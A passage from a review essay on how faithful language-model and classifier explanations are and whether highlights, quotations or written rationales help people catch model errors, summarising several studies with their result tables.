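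Sensitivity to trivial changes is a serious problem for the insertion test. A building's colour seems irrelevant to whether a man is outdoors, so "greyish" may have changed the label only by disturbing the sentence. If most other adjectives in that position would have changed the label, an explanation that cited the greyish building would be misleading too. Researchers could check this by inserting several unrelated words in the same place.

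The objections matter less for the predictions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Its altered texts describe real people, and random variation in a model's answers would make those answers harder to predict with or without the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues set this kind of test aside in a footnote, so their paper isn't a direct reply. They argue that models lack access to the process behind their outputs, but the advantage of a model's own explanations is some evidence against that.

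Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A medical model, for instance, could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor would assess the explanation as an argument, mainly by checking that the evidence is real and supports the diagnosis. But the researchers also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs some test of faithfulness.

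On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests that explanations from good models contain information about how those models will judge similar cases, at least for yes-or-no questions about short profiles. But they are not reliable enough for a reader to trust a particular one. The study compared free-text explanations with each other, so it doesn't show whether a few highlighted words would have helped as much. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because it compares the model's own reasons with spans from an attribution method that the researchers put into sentences.

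### A comparison with simple classifiers

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared free-text explanations with the word weights of a linear classifier. Such a classifier scores each label by adding up a weight for each word, so anyone can see which words support or oppose a label. For each text, Patil took the five words that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most opposed it, then counted how many of them appeared in the explanation that DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, gave for its own prediction. The table shows the average shares, in per cent, for one type of linear classifier.

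| Dataset | Supporting words, right predictions | Supporting words, wrong predictions | Opposing words, right predictions | Opposing words, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of entity | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| News topics | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Film reviews | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's explanations contained more of the supporting words and fewer of the opposing ones when it was right than when it was wrong. This resembles the link that Elbakian and Carton found between bad quotations and wrong labels, and might seem to offer a way to spot errors.

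However, the pattern could arise simply because explanations support the label they accompany. Suppose a review is positive overall but calls the plot "dull", and the linear classifier labels it positive. If DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels the review negative and cites "dull", the word is a relevant reason for that label, but the method counts it as opposing evidence because it opposes the classifier's label. A disagreement between the two models could still serve as a warning, but comparing their labels would be easier than comparing words.

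Patil states that the comparison doesn't measure faithfulness to the language model's own process. A deletion test on the news items suggests why this matters. DeepSeek-R1 was 84.7% accurate on the full texts, 84.8% without the top supporting words, 85.4% without random words, and 87.7% without the opposing words. Removing the supporting words therefore had little effect on its overall accuracy, although its explanations often mentioned them. It may still have used those words when they were there, since news items tend to repeat their topic in several words.

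### Free text written from highlighted spans

Some researchers use highlights to guide free-text explanations. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) do this with G-Tex, the method in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*. They first train a model to predict only labels, and use its attention weights to find important words, pairs of words or pairs of spans. They then turn these into a graph of links between tokens. A second model, with an extra layer that passes information along those links, learns to produce a label together with a free-text explanation.

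They used the original insertion test on two older models, T5 and BART. The table gives the results for T5 in per cent, where lower is better. "All texts" is the share of texts in which an inserted word changed the label and the explanation didn't mention that word. "Changed labels" gives the same failures as a share of the texts where an insertion changed the label. The tasks are classifying sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and spotting which of two statements defies common sense (ComVE).

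| Method | e-SNLI, all texts | e-SNLI, changed labels | ComVE, all texts | ComVE, changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 17.7 | 47.7 | 69.0 | 92.4 |
| Important words listed after the input | 14.7 | 43.6 | 68.9 | 93.3 |
| G-Tex with words | 11.1 | 33.8 | 57.5 | 90.5 |
| G-Tex with pairs of spans | 10.1 | 33.3 | 76.4 | 89.6 |

On e-SNLI, G-Tex's explanations omit the influential word in a third of the texts whose labels changed, compared with almost half without highlights. Simply listing the important words helps less.

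On ComVE, highlighting words lowers the share of failures among all texts (the first ComVE column) by more than 11 points, but among texts with changed labels by only two. Most of the improvement must come from the model changing its label less often, in about 63% of texts instead of 75%. The model is therefore more stable, but its explanations are hardly more faithful. BART shows the same pattern on this task. Its failures fall from 70.5% to 58.3% of all texts, the largest drop that Yuan and colleagues report, but only from 91.1% to 87.9% of texts with changed labels.

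There are two further reasons for caution. First, highlights may encourage a model to repeat more of the input, whether or not the repeated words mattered, and this version of the test doesn't penalise needless mentions. Second, the highlights come from the first model, while the explanation accompanies the second model's prediction. If the two models reach the same label for different reasons, the highlights will guide the explanation towards the first model's reasons instead of the second's.

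Other hybrids need no extra training. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) have a language model write an explanation and then revise it over several rounds, using either its own criticism or a list of important input words from an attribution method as feedback. They report that the revised explanations are more faithful. Sun's thesis describes CLUE, a fact-checking method that uses linked spans to steer a model as it explains why it is uncertain. The explanation refers to specific places where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict, which a reader can look up.

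A hybrid explanation, in which a language model puts highlighted spans into words, is easiest to check if the reader also gets the spans, which can go through the quotation and dependence checks. The sentences connecting the spans need separate checking because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues warn, the model may leave some spans out or invent causal claims about them. The table compares free-text explanations with spans on each check.

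| Check | Extractive spans | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A program can match the whole rationale against the input. | A program can match only the phrases copied from the input. Other facts need an outside source. |
| Dependence | Researchers can delete or replace the span and rerun the model, but the altered text may be unnatural. | Researchers can insert a word and look for it in the new explanation, or test whether the explanation helps predict other answers. Neither test shows that every stated reason influenced the prediction. |
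| Support | The reader sees the evidence itself but has to supply any missing facts, inferences or rules. | The explanation can state the missing facts, inferences and rules, but the reader has to judge whether they are true and ignore any restatement of the label. |

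## User studies: whether evidence and highlights help people catch errors

A reader can see a genuine, relevant quotation and still accept a wrong answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers ask people to make a series of decisions with a model's advice, include some wrong advice, and vary what else people see. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice. Complementary performance means a person and a model together are more accurate than either is alone.

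Complementary performance is a demanding standard, and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier experiments that fell short of it. In one, by Lai and colleagues, crowd workers had to tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones. They got 51.1% right on their own, about the same as guessing, and 74.6% with a classifier's predictions and highlighted words, but the classifier alone got 87.0%. A low rate of overreliance isn't enough to establish complementary performance, since someone who rejects all advice never accepts wrong advice.

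### A path through a maze

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its example is a model that predicts whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the model outputs only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the model also outputs the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall.

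They compare the drawn path to a certificate in the theory of computation, a proposed solution that anyone can check quickly even if finding it was slow. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no connected points match may take a very long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

Such a check may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the maze could still have another path. The check can also fail if the question changes slightly. Suppose the maze has three exits and the model says which one is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that a path to that exit would hardly help, because the person would need to compare it with the shortest paths to the other two. Similarly, a rationale often shows the reader evidence for "positive" but not how much evidence there is for "negative".

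When checking is easy, even a poor model can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can recognise every right answer, they accept those and solve the rest alone:

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

The team is slightly better than the person, and far better than the model.

Highlighted text sometimes lets a reader check an answer without reading the rest. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the highlighted sentence from a trusted source says Ulm, the reader can stop there, because a later sentence is unlikely to change his birthplace. Fok and Weld contrast this with a film review that a model wrongly labels positive. The highlights mark real praise for the special effects and the theme, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader still has to read the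 whole review, because its verdict can change in the last line.

### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from published experiments and judged whether the explanations let people verify the model's answers. In 21 results, the explanations did not, and the team of person and model did not outperform both the person alone and the model alone. In five, the explanations did, and the team outperformed both. These five covered maze solving, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. In the remaining three, the team outperformed both, but it also did so when people saw only the model's answer and confidence, so the improvement can't be attributed to the explanations.

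Five of the 29 results are for text highlights: two on deceptive reviews and one each on toxic comments, fraud and sentiment. None showed a gain attributable to the highlights.

The theory fits the results almost too well, given that Fok and Weld themselves decided, after the results were public, which explanations allowed verification. They also describe verification as a matter of degree but record it as yes or no, which leaves room for judgement. A stronger test would classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments. Still, the kind of explanation alone can't account for the pattern, because written rationales appear among both the successes and the failures.

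### Highlights on beer reviews

Many earlier studies used models that were much more accurate than people, which left people little to contribute. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the model and the average person were about equally accurate. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and covered beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations were highlights for the reviews and written arguments for the logic questions.

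In a pilot study, three groups of 50 people judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews. The first group saw the classifier's prediction and its confidence. The second also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction. The third saw highlights for both labels, in different colours.

In this pilot, neither highlighting words for the predicted label nor highlighting words for both labels significantly changed people's accuracy. Highlights for the predicted label helped slightly when the prediction was right and lowered accuracy when it was wrong. The drop was smaller when both labels were highlighted, presumably because the opposing words encouraged people to keep reading. The classifier was linear and the highlights came from its own word weights, so poor attribution is unlikely to explain the result.

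In the main study, teams of people and the model outperformed either one alone in every condition, but they did not do significantly better with explanations than when shown the model's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative label only when the model was unsure, but this did not significantly improve performance either.

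### Passages compared with written explanations

Newer experiments test larger pieces of evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers, such as a study's location, supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three paragraphs a search program ranked highest, and one had a language model's explanation of the answer.

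| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

I calculated the last two rows from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. They show why overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The groups didn't differ significantly in total correct judgements, yet people with the written explanation missed more than half of the errors. They made up for it by accepting nearly all of the right answers, which were the majority.

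The comparison is somewhat unfair to written explanations because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. A model prompted to look for mistakes might have helped more.

People did somewhat better with the full article than with the paragraphs when the answer was a list or summary, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A few paragraphs can easily leave out part of what a summary should cover.

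### Quotations with and without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested word-for-word quotations more directly in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The Google DeepMind researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An assistant model searched the web, selected quotations of a couple of sentences each, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of participants saw different parts of this output.

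The interface guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, but warned readers that any quotation might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. Readers therefore only had to check whether it supported the claim.

The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and it was right on only 60.5% of them. When it was right, people who saw the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than those without help. Search results without the selected quotations made no measurable difference.

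This is encouraging for quotations, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and only the quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, at least one comparison would still produce a p-value that low nearly one time in five.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues also found that people and the assistant did better together than either did alone. They used the assistant's verdicts for the sentences where its confidence was high. For the rest, they took a majority vote of people who were shown quotations. This got 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 80.6% for a majority vote of people without help. Dividing the work in the same way but without quotations reached 89.3%, so the division accounted for a little under half of the gain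 over the assistant alone. In a later round, when the participants had more practice, the same arrangement reached 90.3% without quotations. By then quotations brought no significant benefit, and showing the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy.

### Highlights that link an answer to its question

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights closer to an extractive rationale. They prompted language models to mark the key facts in a question, then mark the same facts wherever the answer used them. Matching colours let a reader see which part of the question each statement in the answer refers to.

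Under a time limit, the highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise right answers. But when the answer was wrong, people were more likely to believe it with the highlights than without them. One plausible reason is that the highlights show where a number came from but not whether the model did the right calculation with it. For example, the model could use every fact in the question but add where it should subtract.

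An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar danger in fluent explanations. People who read ChatGPT's explanations of factual claims did worse than chance when the explanations were wrong. Retrieved passages didn't mislead people on these hard claims, but people who read them were still only 54% accurate, compared with 49% for people with no help.

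Some designers try to make people think before they accept an answer, such as by asking for their own judgement first. *VArify* (2026), a system for checking answers about food science, combines such interruptions with evidence that users can inspect and repair. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), earlier interventions of this kind reduced overreliance without making people better at deciding when to rely on the model. People may have become more sceptical of all answers, whether right or wrong.

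### Whole documents in a fact-checking task

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. A language model predicted whether each claim was true, with a stated level of certainty. Half of the predictions were wrong, and high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong ones.

One group of participants saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE, which builds on agreeing and conflicting spans. The third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. All participants could open two evidence documents per claim, and then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

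| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Based the decision partly on the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Based the decision partly on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

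Across all groups, people used 73.4% of the correct predictions and 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. People could name several sources for each decision, and they reported using the evidence for 67.8% of decisions, the explanation for 51.8%, the verdict for 41.1% and the certainty for 31.0%.

Warren and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy score. If using a right prediction and declining a wrong one both count as correct, people were correct about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always accepting or always declining. This scoring is generous, because someone who asked for more research may only have been unsure, without noticing an error.

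The certainty figures also influenced people, who used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, even though certainty was unrelated to correctness in this experiment.

Participants opened whole evidence documents with no spans marked. The explanations quoted phrases from the documents, which may have helped people find the relevant part, but the experiment didn't test highlighting. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the model's output. This is plausible, but every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them.

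The experiment shows that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand: 205 of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time. In the pre-tests, when the question was whether the claim was true, participants often read the evidence and ignored the model. The researchers had to change the question and add a time limit to make people pay attention to the model's advice.

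### Ratings without any errors to catch

People often like written explanations better than highlights. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people both kinds for six product reviews, each of which a model had labelled fake or genuine. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The written explanations won on all six qualities:

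| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Lower mental effort | 0.83 |

These ratings don't show that written explanations help people detect errors, because ChatGPT had classified every review correctly. An explanation that makes people trust a right label may make them trust a wrong one just as much, in which case a high persuasiveness score would be a bad sign. "Help with the decision" was also a rating, so it doesn't show whether anyone decided better.

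The six scores are also not independent evidence. Satisfaction and ease of understanding correlated at about 0.99, and only mental effort was clearly distinct from the rest. Most people apparently formed one general opinion and based several of their ratings on it.

One of the written explanations shows the problem with rating how convincing a reason is. It calls a review fake partly because the reviewer bought the toy both as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son. It describes this as a contradiction, but a parent can buy the same toy twice. The review was fake, so this weak reason supported a correct answer. The model wrote the explanation in response to a prompt for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation".

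The highlights were also at a disadvantage because they came from a different classifier and marked single words, although fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Naveed and colleagues say the comparison applies to fake reviews and doesn't show that written explanations are better in general. A fairer test of error detection would include wrong labels and measure how often people rejected them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes a measure of this kind, based on whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

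### When faithfulness still matters

Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with a model's advice. They argue that for a single decision, it doesn't matter whether the model used the highlighted sentence, as long as that sentence settles the question.

In the study by Irons and colleagues, people caught about four fifths of the errors using paragraphs that a search program had picked because they shared words with the model's answer. The program had no information about how the model had produced that answer, so the paragraphs were not an account of its reasoning. The highlights in the beer pilot came directly from the classifier's own weights, but they didn't improve accuracy.

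The claim is weaker when the evidence can't settle the answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor can't use that highlight to verify the diagnosis, but has reason to distrust the diagnosis because of it. This distrust is justified only if the highlight shows what the model used, or if bad highlights and wrong diagnoses tend to occur together. Otherwise, the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis because of a faulty highlight. Elbakian and Carton found that bad quotations and wrong labels do occur together to some extent.

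Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations could teach people over time what a model is good at. This learning may be slow, since the graduate students in a small study by Zheng and colleagues were not much better than chance at predicting a selector's choices.

Their argument deliberately leaves out debugging and auditing. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of debugging. A restaurant serves only steak tartare, a customer won't eat raw meat, and GPT-4o mini correctly advises against the restaurant. The developer knows the answer is right and wants to know whether the model reached it for the right reason, so a quotation that merely justifies the answer would not help.

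CafGa lets the developer choose which phrases to score. When the developer split the relevant sentences into smaller phrases, the scores highlighted the key facts, and a measure of fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This measure is a form of dependence check, calculated by removing and restoring phrases and tracking the model's answer. It supports the claim that the phrases influenced the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model connected tartare with raw meat as a person would.

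Boyle and colleagues had ten people make such explanations and asked four experts to compare them with automatic ones. The experts preferred the human-made ones in 64% of cases. Like the ratings of fake-review explanations, this result is a preference and doesn't show that anyone found more faults in a model.

An auditor needs explanations to be faithful because a lender's model might reject applicants for their neighbourhood while the text spans given as explanations mention their low income. Only a test of what the model's decisions depend on would expose this.

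The support check is enough to contest a bad reason, as with the barbecue comment. Someone who suspects the model reacted to words outside the given span needs the dependence check.
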